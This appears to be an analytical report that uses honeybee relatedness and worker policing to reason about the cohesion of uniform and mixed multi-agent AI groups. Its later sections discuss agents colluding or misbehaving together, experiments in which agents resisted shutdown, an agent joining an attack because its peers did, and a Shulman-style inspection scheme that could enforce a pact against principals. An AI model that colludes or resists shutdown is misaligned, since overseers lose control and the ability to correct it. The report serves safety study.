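# Whether mixed-model AI collectives trade internal cohesion for capability

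## Relatedness, diversity and policing in insect colonies

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work on a task together, dividing the labour, exchanging messages and checking one another's output. The group may consist of copies of one system or combine systems from several developers. Different systems have different skills and make different mistakes, which is the case for combining them, but they may also pursue different goals. Biologists have studied a similar problem in social insects since the 1960s, especially in the honeybee (*Apis mellifera*), whose queen mates with many males. This makes her workers more varied but less closely related, so they have less of a genetic stake in one another's reproduction. How far the comparison applies to AI depends on what happens in the hive, which is more complicated than the usual summary.

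### What a colony gains from many fathers

A honeybee colony has one queen, who lays nearly all the eggs, and up to 50,000 female workers, who build the comb, nurse the brood and collect food. The queen mates with ten to twenty males and stores their sperm, so the workers share a mother but have many different fathers. Most social insect queens mate with only one or two males, and for a long time nobody knew how honeybees benefited from mating with more.

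Mattila and Seeley (2007), in *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success*, summarise an experiment comparing colonies whose queens carried the sperm of 15 males with colonies whose queens carried the sperm of only one. The experiment followed both groups as they founded new nests, a dangerous time because the bees have to build comb from nothing and store enough honey before winter to survive it. With worker populations of equal size and the same flowers available, the diverse colonies foraged at rates 27 to 78 per cent higher on most days. Cornell University's release on the work, *Genetic diversity in honeybee colonies boosts productivity* (2007), describes the diverse colonies as far more successful at building comb and surviving their first winter.

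The design compares only two extremes, and one of them, a honeybee queen with a single mate, is artificial. It therefore cannot show whether a colony benefits more from fifteen fathers than from five.

Temperature control is the best-understood example of how genetic variety helps a colony. Workers cool the brood nest by fanning their wings, and each starts to fan at a temperature that depends partly on her genes. If all the workers had the same threshold, National Geographic's *Genetic diversity gives honeybees an edge* explains, the colony would tend either to ignore a change or to overreact, with the entire hive fanning at once. When thresholds vary, more workers fan as the nest gets hotter. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) found that brood nests stayed at a steadier temperature in colonies with several fathers than in colonies with one. Mattila and Seeley suspected that variety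 helps in a similar way in foraging, where a colony depends on some workers being quick to perform the waggle dance, which directs others to a new patch of flowers.

Diversity helps a colony because workers behave differently, and harms it because they have different reproductive interests. In a beehive, the queen's many matings produce both differences, so they always occur together. But a colony whose workers had varied response thresholds and identical reproductive interests would keep a steady temperature without the harm.

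### Hamilton's rule and the relatedness of workers

The cost side starts from a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another at its own expense can still spread, provided that the animal receiving the help is likely enough to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as

rB > C

where C is the reproduction that the helper gives up, B is the extra reproduction that the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, the degree to which the two share genes beyond the population average. Suppose that helping costs a worker one offspring and gives her relative three. At r = 0.5 the left side is 1.5 and the helping gene spreads. At r = 0.3 it is 0.9 and the gene dies out, although nothing about the help itself has changed.

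To find r for two workers in a hive one needs a peculiarity of bees, ants and wasps. Females grow from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes. Males grow from unfertilised eggs and have one set, which comes from the mother, so all the sperm of a given male are genetically identical. Now take two daughters of the same queen. Half of each daughter's genes come from the queen, and the chance that both received the same copy of any one of them is 1/2, so the mother's side contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The other half comes from the father. Daughters of one father match completely on that half, which contributes 1/2, and daughters of unrelated fathers share nothing there beyond the population average. If the queen has k mates and each fathers an equal share of a large workforce, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k. Their average relatedness is therefore

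r = 1/4 + 1/(2k)

which gives 0.75 for one mate, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for ten. It never falls below 0.25, because the shared mother is always there. Most of the drop also comes early: a second mate lowers r by 0.25, while going from ten mates to twenty lowers it by only 0.025.

The most important conflict is over who produces the males. Workers in most of these species cannot mate, but they have functioning ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to her brother, a son of the queen, so every worker has a genetic incentive to lay. But a colony would starve if every worker laid eggs and none foraged, so at some intermediate share of layers, another worker would gain nothing by switching from work to laying.

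Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate that share from Hamilton's rule. Let e workers lay and w workers work. A worker who switches to laying gets a fraction 1/e of the colony's males replaced by her own sons, and her gain is (1/e)(r_s − r_m), where r_s is her relatedness to a son and r_m her relatedness to the average male in the colony. She also makes the colony less productive by a fraction 1/w, at a cost of (1/w)(r_f + r_m), with r_f her relatedness to the young queens that the colony raises. Setting gain equal to cost gives

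e/(e + w) = (r_s − r_m)/(r_f + r_s)

In a large colony without policing, nearly all males are workers' sons. This raises the weight of males in the future gene pool, so r_s becomes 1, and r_m and r_f both equal r, the relatedness among workers. The formula then simplifies to (1 − r)/(1 + r). If the queen has one mate, 14 per cent of workers should lay, rising to 33 per cent with two mates and 54 per cent with ten.

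In a normal honeybee colony, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to lay eggs. If relatedness alone determined worker behaviour, about half would be idle and laying, because more fathers mean lower relatedness, and lower relatedness leads more workers to put their own reproduction first.

Relatedness alone would not prevent conflict in a single-father colony either. Queens of the stingless bee genus *Melipona* mate with only one male, and their larvae grow up in closed cells of a single size, so workers cannot ration a larva's food to stop her from becoming a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers use a similar calculation to predict that 20 per cent of female larvae will become queens, and up to 20 per cent do. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, so the workers kill the rest.

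### Why workers eat one another's eggs

Other workers are a large part of what keeps honeybee workers from laying eggs. In 1984 Christopher Starr pointed out that, in her own interests, a worker should raise her fellow workers' sons if the queen mated once, but only the queen's sons if the queen mated more than twice. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) recounts that Starr made a verbal argument from relatedness but did not model how such behaviour would evolve. In 1988 Francis Ratnieks provided an explicit population-genetic model and named the behaviour "worker policing".

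The condition takes a few lines of arithmetic. A worker who eats another worker's egg makes room for one of the queen's, so in effect she exchanges a nephew for a brother. Her relatedness to the son of a full sister is 3/8 and to the son of a half-sister 1/8. A fraction 1/k of the other workers are full sisters, so her average relatedness to their sons is

(1/k)(3/8) + (1 − 1/k)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

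A worker's relatedness to a brother is 1/4 however many mates the queen had. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4k), where k is the number of mates. Policing replaces those sons with brothers, so it benefits her genetically when k is greater than 2. It makes no difference when k is 2 and is a disadvantage when k is 1.

| Mates of the queen | Relatedness among workers | Worker to brothers | Worker to other workers' sons | Expected share of layers without policing |
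|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 54% |

The argument assumes that workers cannot tell a full sister's egg from a half-sister's. If they could, they would do best to spare the first and eat the second, and the colony would split along paternal lines. Even with policing, a worker is still more closely related to her own son (0.5) than to anyone else's, so selection favours workers that both lay eggs and eat the eggs of others. Policing can therefore hold a colony together without bringing its workers' interests any closer.

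Colony size also affects policing. In small colonies, such as those of bumblebees, the queen eats workers' eggs. Ratnieks observes in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides, that one queen could never police tens of thousands of workers this way, whereas mutual policing grows with the colony because each additional worker who might lay eggs can also police the others.

### The egg-removal experiment

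Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea in 1989, in *Worker policing in the honeybee*. They took male eggs laid by queens and male eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies, and moved them into neighbouring cells of the same comb. They then placed the comb in a third hive, between frames of brood and above a grid that kept the resident queen away. After 24 hours, 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7 per cent) and 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent) remained. Because handling and the strange hive affected both kinds of egg alike, the effect of policing can be judged from the ratio of the survival rates, which indicates that it was about 98.5 per cent effective.

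More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, but later measurements on eggs that nobody had moved suggest that handling with forceps caused most of this loss. Over two days, workers wrongly removed 9.6 per cent of queen-laid eggs from the cells meant for males and 4.1 per cent from the cells meant for workers. A colony can tolerate these errors because the queen refilled most of the emptied cells within three days.

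Pirk and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2004, that worker-laid eggs are less viable and workers are removing dead ones. Ratnieks and Wenseleers answer that honeybee workers do not remove dead queen-laid eggs, and that queenless colonies routinely rear large batches of workers' sons, which would be impossible if the eggs were not viable. The second point seems hard to refute, though worker-laid eggs could still be somewhat weaker on average.

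Even in undisturbed hives that look harmonious from outside, a few workers keep laying eggs and the others keep eating them. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, calls this a stalemate. Visscher used genetic markers to identify workers' eggs in colonies with a queen and estimated that they made up about 7 per cent of all male eggs, laid by roughly one worker in ten thousand. Almost none of these eggs become adults. In an earlier count of 28,980 adult males, 37 were workers' sons.

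Some workers evade policing. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe Cape honeybees, a South African subspecies whose workers invade the colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs there. The residents fail to remove these eggs, possibly because they chemically resemble a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen, who would otherwise eat their eggs.

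### Low relatedness, less selfishness

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) asked whether policing reduces the number of workers who try to reproduce. They gathered figures for nine wasp species and the honeybee, all with one queen per colony. For each species, the figures included the relatedness among workers and the effectiveness of policing, defined as one minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs. They also included the share of workers with active ovaries, found by dissection, both in normal colonies and in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing ceases.

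| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
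| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

As expected, fewer workers reproduce where policing is more effective (a correlation of −0.94). In colonies with a queen, higher relatedness goes with more worker reproduction (0.82), the reverse of what one would expect from Hamilton's rule alone. In colonies without a queen, and so without policing, higher relatedness goes with less worker reproduction (−0.79), as the rule implies. The honeybee fits both patterns, with the least related workers of the ten species, the fewest who reproduce while the queen lives and the most who do so after she is gone.

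Wenseleers and Ratnieks attribute this to two opposing effects of low relatedness. It makes each worker more willing to lay eggs, but also more willing to eat the eggs other workers lay. In the honeybee and the two wasps with perfect policing scores, the second effect far outweighs the first. Someone predicting the amount of conflict within colonies from relatedness alone would rank them in reverse order.

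This pattern should not be read as a law, because the sample has only ten species and the paper wasp is an outlier.

After correction for the species' common ancestry, the link between relatedness and worker reproduction is only just significant (p = 0.04), while the link with policing remains clearly significant. Individual species also depart from these trends. In the Norwegian wasp, policing is 94 per cent effective, yet the share of workers with active ovaries is the same with a queen as without one. The formula for unpoliced colonies predicts the order of species better than the amounts. It gives 54 per cent for the honeybee, where dissection found 36, and 17 per cent for the Norwegian wasp, where dissection found 8.

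Policing deters honeybee workers from laying only in an evolutionary sense, because their restraint is inherited. Eating an egg does nothing to the worker who laid it, but over many generations selection has reduced the tendency to lay in species where laying seldom succeeds. Some ants do punish the offender directly, and their aggression can make a laying worker's ovaries shrink.

Biologists have disagreed about whether low relatedness causes policing. Hammond and Keller compared 50 species in 2004 and found no apparent effect of relatedness on whose sons the colony reared, but Wenseleers and Ratnieks found one in a larger comparison of 109 species. According to the abstract that Ratnieks reproduces in his slides, workers policed in all 7 of the species where they were more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and in 7 of the 34 where they were not. Workers' sons made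 up 0.14 per cent of males in the first group and 14 per cent in the second, though these percentages come from a somewhat different set of species. The larger study makes a good case that relatedness matters, but relatedness does not readily explain policing in those 7 of 34 species, or in the hornet, whose queens usually mate once. A laying worker does less work, so policing can evolve from its benefit to colony productivity alone, as well as from conflicting interests.

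### How a group comes to act as a unit

A honeybee colony often behaves like a single animal. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) gives the example of nectar collection. A forager who can unload quickly on her return dances more vigorously and recruits more foragers. One who has to wait performs a different dance, which recruits more workers to process the nectar. The colony thus matches its nectar supply to its processing capacity without any bee directing the work. Moving together is weak evidence of a common purpose, though, since the members of a bird flock, which Strassmann and Queller contrast with the colony, compete for food and hide behind one another from predators.

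Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen set out in 2009 to establish when one may properly treat a group as an adapted unit in its own right. *Team approach appears to work best for insect colonies* (2009), a press report on their work, gives the two routes they found: the members are so closely related that they carry the same genes, or some form of policing suppresses competition among them. The Price equation, a standard accounting identity for evolutionary change, makes it easy to see why there are two. For groups of equal size, and with average fitness set to 1, the change that selection causes in a trait is

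Cov(W, P) + E[Cov(w, p)]

The first term is the covariance, across groups, between a group's average fitness W and its average genetic value P for the trait, and it measures selection between groups. The second is the covariance between fitness w and genetic value p among the members within a group, averaged over all groups, and it measures internal competition. A covariance is zero if either quantity does not vary. The second term is therefore zero when each group consists of clones, which all have the same p, or when policing is complete, which gives all members the same w however much they differ genetically. In both cases, only selection between groups remains.

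Both conditions are strict. Gardner and Grafen (2009) justified the idea only where selection within the group is completely absent, and they treated all members as interchangeable, which a queen and her workers are not. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the result to colonies with one reproducing queen and workers who never reproduce, where they assume there is no internal competition. If the workers' genes shape how the colony behaves, some relatedness between workers and queen is still needed to guarantee that selection on colonies has something heritable to act on. Honeybees only approximate this case, because their workers can lay eggs and occasionally do. Near-identity doesn't eliminate conflict either. Strassmann and Queller point out that even an ordinary body contains selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA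 that copy themselves at the body's expense.

David Queller has drawn a related distinction between two ways in which separate living things have combined into larger ones. In a *fraternal* transition, similar units join, as when cells descended from one cell stay together and form an animal, or when sisters form an insect colony. Kinship makes cooperation easy from the start, and some members can give up reproduction altogether because their relatives pass on the same genes. The early gains come mainly from numbers, and specialisation follows later. In an *egalitarian* transition, different kinds of units join. The standard example is the complex cell, which arose when one kind of microbe began living inside another and became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy. The partners bring different abilities from the outset, but they aren't kin, so neither will give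 up its own reproduction for the other. The union lasts only if both continue to reproduce and neither can profit by exploiting its partner. The honeybee colony is a fraternal group that has acquired some internal variety, so it needs some of the restraint that unlike partners need.

### Models, instances, agents and principals

In AI, a *model* is a trained set of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how a system turns input into output. A *training run* produces these weights by adjusting them step by step on data or practice tasks. Two models differ if they come from different developers or different training runs, although they may still have much in common because developers use overlapping data and similar methods.

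An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text and other material it is currently working from). A developer can run thousands of instances of a model at once, all with the same weights. An *agent* is an instance with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, and a task that it pursues over many steps. A *uniform collective* is a group of agents that all run on the same model, and a *mixed collective* is a group that runs on two or more models.

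The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A worker bee has no principal, because her stake in the colony comes from her descent. Two agents running on the same model can act for a buyer and a seller who want opposite things, and two agents from rival developers can act for the same customer.

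## Theory: what could take the place of relatedness among AI systems

In a beehive, two full sisters have a common origin, tend to behave alike and gain from many of the same outcomes. Anyone who measures relatedness (r) in a colony therefore learns something about all three.

No single number measures relatedness among AI systems. One could call two agents related if they run on the same weights, come from the same training run, make the same choice in the same situation, or share an *objective*, meaning whatever an agent is in fact pursuing, whether its principal assigned it or the model acquired it in training. People who expect copies of one model to stick together usually infer shared objectives from shared weights, and that inference needs an argument.

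### How origin, behaviour and objectives come apart

Shared weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, because a language model's behaviour also depends on its context and usually on a random draw. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent would rarely meet an exact copy of itself, since the copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Models from different developers, meanwhile, can behave very much alike. The paper cites studies that found strong resemblances in their creative output, their errors, the attacks that work on them and their choices in strategic games. Overlapping training data is a likely cause.

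Objectives vary even more freely. A principal can give an agent a new goal in one sentence and give another instance of the same model the opposite goal. But principals don't fully control objectives, because training leaves tendencies that every instance of a model carries into every job, such as being cautious about certain requests or pursuing high scores too hard. Two different models with identical instructions may therefore pursue slightly different goals.

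Natural selection gives related insects shared interests, as Hamilton's rule describes. AI systems do not reproduce on their own. Developers decide which models to train, copy and retire, and an instance that helps another instance of the same model does not normally cause more copies of that model to exist. So evolution gives no reason to expect a model to favour its own copies. Only experiments can establish whether a model does favour them, and if it does, the cause must lie in its training or in its reasoning about the situation.

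### Four combinations of model and objective

Agents in a group can share a model, an objective, both, or neither, which gives four kinds of group. The table shows what one would expect of each kind from the insect analogy. *Cohesion* means how far the members act toward a common end without working against one another.

| | Same objective | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | High cohesion and little need for policing, but a narrow range of skills, as in a colony with one father | No clear expectation: high cohesion if shared weights count as relatedness, conflict if shared objectives do |
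| **Different models** | No clear expectation: a wide range of skills either way, with conflict if shared weights count as relatedness and high cohesion if shared objectives do | A wide range of skills and much conflict, so that the group needs policing or terms that benefit every member |

The analogy is clear only where model and objective vary together, as genes and reproductive interests do in a hive. The other two cases, agents with the same model but different objectives and agents with different models but the same objective, have no good counterpart among insects, since genetically identical animals have the same reproductive interests. Both cases are common in practice because an agent's model does not determine whom it works for.

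The different-model, same-objective cell matters most for anyone designing a team. It resembles the imaginary colony of varied workers with identical reproductive interests. If real mixed teams belong in that cell, they need not trade cohesion for capability. They face the tradeoff to the extent that different training gives models different objectives under the same instructions, or that models treat different models worse than copies of themselves.

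### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made an early argument that copies would come to act as one body. The argument was about a different kind of AI, brain emulations, which are hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

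The argument starts with what operators could gain by copying emulations. An operator could save an emulation's state when it is rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards to free the hardware for another. Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Experiments on the emulations could bring larger gains. Operators could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest.

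All of this works far better if the emulations accept deletion, since one that cares about its own survival would rather escape. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept it. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, being deleted and replaced with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives the destruction of their body and its exact reconstruction elsewhere. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do, if copies remain to carry it on. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make those copies care about one another.

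Regularly deleting copies also keeps a group's values uniform. Copies would normally diverge as their experiences differed, but a copy that runs only briefly doesn't have time to change much. An operator could therefore test one saved state exhaustively and trust any number of copies made from it.

Competition would then favour superorganisms. Cheap copying pushes wages down to the cost of running the hardware, so a lineage with even a modest advantage can outbid its rivals for computers, and emulations that insist on their own survival can no longer afford to run. A country that forbids the practice risks falling behind one that allows it. Shulman adds a military case in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace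 its lost members from saved copies and so would regard the losses as routine. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless some global authority held these pressures in check.

The premise about copying holds fully for language models. Operators start each instance from the same saved weights and end it when the job is done. They don't need its consent, so the willingness to be deleted, which much of Shulman's argument depends on, matters less. It still matters somewhat, because language-model agents have resisted shutdown to complete a goal in experiments cited in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026). But an agent that resists shutdown to finish its task isn't showing loyalty to its lineage.

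Resets only partly prevent drift. An instance's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so a fresh instance starts without the last one's drift. But during a long task, an agent can drift far from where it began as its context accumulates, and agents that leave notes or send messages can pass that drift on to others. Shulman's remedy of short-lived instances is available, but it conflicts with demand for agents that can work for days.

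The premise about selection is the weakest. Developers and customers choose among language models, which do not earn wages and spend them on computers. Both groups have strong reason to drop a model whose instances serve their own lineage at the customer's expense, if they notice. This could change if organisations began to multiply. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt proposes that businesses staffed partly by AI agents could copy those agents along with their accumulated knowledge and hire people where needed, producing offspring businesses that inherit their traits. Selection would then act on whole businesses and favour those whose members work closely together. Schönfeldt presents this as a preliminary theoretical result. Such selection would favour cohesive mixed teams as much as cohesive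 uniform ones.

All copies of an emulated person start with that person's projects and loyalties, whereas instances of a language model start with common tendencies but take most of their aims from their users. Shulman's argument therefore gives good reason to expect vast numbers of near-identical, disposable workers, but much less reason to expect that they will have an aim of their own.

### Cooperation between copies that want different things

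Copies may be able to cooperate without a common aim. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two self-interested players who choose independently therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

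*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) also gives each player in this game, before they choose, a number that measures how differently the two players make this particular decision. In the paper's simplest example, each principal submits a policy that cooperates only if this number is no greater than the policy's threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

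If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, the reported difference never exceeds 1, and both players always cooperate and get 3. Now let one principal try to gain an advantage by lowering its threshold to 0.9. The gap becomes 0.1. The altered policy cooperates when 0.1 plus the error is at most 0.9, which happens 80 per cent of the time, and the other policy cooperates when 0.1 plus the error is at most 1, which happens 90 per cent of the time. A player in this game gets 1 for defecting plus 3 if the other cooperates, so the would-be exploiter now expects

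0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9

which is less than 3. By trying to exploit the other policy, the principal has made its own policy less like it, and the resulting loss of cooperation costs more than the extra defection gains. Neither principal cares about the other's payoff at any point. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could cooperate in this way while wanting opposite things.

Mutual defection is also a stable outcome. Two policies with thresholds of 0 or below always defect, and neither principal gains by changing its threshold alone. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained randomly initialised neural networks against each other in a more complex game, the networks generally ended up defecting against each other. They partially cooperated only after pretraining had taught each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents. Similarity makes cooperation possible,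 but agents must already be disposed to act on it.

Kundu and colleagues put the idea in a form that comes remarkably close to Hamilton's rule. Let b be the probability, as one player sees it, that if it changes its choice the other will change in the same way. Starting from mutual cooperation in the game above, a player who switches to defection expects 1 with probability b and 4 with probability 1 − b, or 4 − 3b in total. Staying with cooperation pays 3, so cooperation is stable when

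3b ≥ 1

or b ≥ 1/3. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so this is Hamilton's condition with b in place of r, apart from the borderline case. But r measures shared genes and b only measures how far two decisions move together. A selfish player with a high b cooperates because it expects the same in return, and it would stop if it learned that the other's choice was already fixed.

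Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice causes, so it should defect even against an exact copy. Under evidential decision theory, the player should cooperate, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. The threshold game avoids the dispute because a principal's choice of policy there causes the reported difference to change. The dispute matters for agents that learn in the middle of a task that they are dealing with something like themselves.

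Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six went from always defecting at a score of 0 to always cooperating at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at higher scores. The ninth model, the older GPT-4o, mixed its choices throughout. The curves are rough because each setting had only ten samples, but the differences between models are too large to be noise.

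The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players, as one would expect if similarity can produce cooperation without shared goals. Similarity also worked without a shared origin. When models read another model's reasoning and judged how closely it resembled their own, they consistently rated the resemblance high. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike, not on whether they ran on the same model. Agents from different developers might therefore also cooperate because they believe they are similar, even if the resemblance is mostly imagined.

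Kundu and colleagues found that similarity scores did much less to promote cooperation when a game had more than two players, and their theory gives a reason. For n agents with pairwise similarity b, they can guarantee only that an equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. At 95 per cent similarity, that limit is 5 per cent for two agents and 37 per cent for ten. The actual loss may be smaller, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows.

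### When seven agents out of ten are enough

The main argument that uniform groups are more dangerous needs no cooperation at all, only correlated choices. Suppose that ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of joining a harmful act, and the act needs seven of them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least seven join is the sum of the binomial probabilities for seven, eight, nine and ten:

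120 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9³ + 45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000091

or about 9 in a million. If their choices are perfectly correlated, all ten join whenever one does, and the act succeeds 10 per cent of the time. That is about 11,000 times as often, although no individual agent has become any worse.

Correlation can matter even when it is far from perfect. Suppose the agents decide independently on 99 occasions out of 100, and on the other one something in their shared surroundings makes them all decide alike. The act then succeeds on about one occasion in a thousand, over a hundred times as often as if they always decided independently. Nearly all of that risk comes from the rare occasions when they decide alike.

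*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) gives a reason to expect instances of the same model to misbehave together. A model may behave well in most contexts and badly in a few. If some feature of a context causes one instance to misbehave, other instances that encounter it are likely to misbehave too. A developer's agents often share a code repository or visit the same websites, so they can encounter the same feature. This can happen without a consistent hidden goal, so evidence that a model has no such goal would not rule it out. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model from theirs, preferably one from a different family.

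But correlation also makes a group refuse together. On average, one agent in ten joins whether or not their choices are correlated, and a perfectly correlated group does nothing harmful 90 per cent of the time. How the two kinds of group compare depends on how many agents the act needs. The table adds an intermediate case with two copies each of five models, in which copies always choose alike and different models choose independently.

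| Agents needed | Ten independent agents | Five models, two copies of each | Ten perfectly correlated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.0009% | 0.05% | 10% |

If a single agent can do the damage, for example by leaking a password, the independent group is more dangerous. If it takes three or more agents, the uniform group is more dangerous, and the difference quickly becomes very large as that number rises. The composition of a mixed group also matters. With seven copies of one model and three of another, the majority model can act without the minority, so the risk is back at 10 per cent.

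The argument assumes that agents on different models decide independently, which is doubtful even before they communicate, given how alike models from different developers can be. Once they can talk, agents in a mixed group can negotiate joint action. An agent that would never join alone may agree to join if six others do, and a persuasive proposal can lead ten agents to the same decision. Agents may also copy each other. Anderson notes that during the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

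Such a bargain needs enforcement, and Shulman describes a method for treaties between rival superorganisms. The parties form joint inspection teams with members from each lineage, any of whom can report cheating by another party. Messages between a team and the outside are short and public, which prevents hidden codes, and regular resets to a saved state stop inspectors from taking secrets back to their own lineage. Shulman intended this for peaceful uses, such as restricting dangerous technology, but the same arrangement could enforce a pact against the agents' principals.

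Bargaining carries a risk of exposure that correlated choice avoids. A monitor might read any offer, and any agent who receives one might report it. Copies that reach the same decision separately don't need to send offers. But agents that merely make the same choice may get in one another's way. An act that needs seven different jobs done will fail if seven copies all pick the same job. This is the difference between cohesion and *conformity*, which means making the same choice whether or not it serves a common end.

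### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for whether a group is acting as a single agent or its members are merely doing the same things. They ask whether treating the group as one rational decision-maker correctly predicts what it will do, including what it would do if circumstances changed. The test doesn't require the members to share intentions or anyone to inspect their internal workings.

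The method compares two causal models. The detailed model includes a separate decision for each member, what each decision affects, and what each member gains. The simplified model replaces those decisions with one decision by a single agent, which chooses whatever best serves its objective. A translation rule maps the detailed model to the simplified one. The analyst changes something in the detailed model, such as a payoff, works out how the members would respond, and translates the result. The analyst also translates the change itself and works out how the single agent would respond. If the two results match for every change under consideration, the simplified model is a valid abstraction and the group counts as a collective agent.

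Even a rock is perfectly rational if its objective is to be indifferent between all outcomes. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They prove that, under a technical condition on the translation, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if all its members keep to fixed policies whatever changes around them. Ten copies of a model that all malfunction on the same trigger, and would do so whether or not it achieved anything, could together cause serious harm without being a non-trivial collective agent.

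The parts of a collective agent can differ in both design and objective. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic's is to predict accurately. Neither has reward itself as its direct objective, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximises reward. By the insect analogy, though, parts that differ in both design and objective should be the least cohesive.

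Conversely, a common objective does not always make two agents one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents may get stuck choosing 0, because either would lose by switching alone. If each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, they would always both choose 1 and would count as a single agent. The way they reason about each other unites them, and copies that recognise their similarity may be better placed to reason this way.

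A group's decision procedure also affects how well it can be modelled as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, with each country voting on how much pollution to allow, and tested whether they could predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their error was 89 per cent lower than that of a baseline that ignored any change in the citizens' preferences. It was 95 per cent lower under a scheme that uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, although the researchers knew in advance that the single-agent model fits that scheme exactly. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the predictions were 9 per cent worse than the baseline. Even then, the country acts like one agent on any given occasion, but nobody can say beforehand which citizen that agent will be.

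So far the framework has been applied only to small, stylised examples. It describes how a group behaves once its members have settled into a stable pattern, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying it to groups of language-model agents in later work. But its test for whether a group acts as one is already separate from any measure of relatedness.

### Corrigible agents that form an incorrigible group

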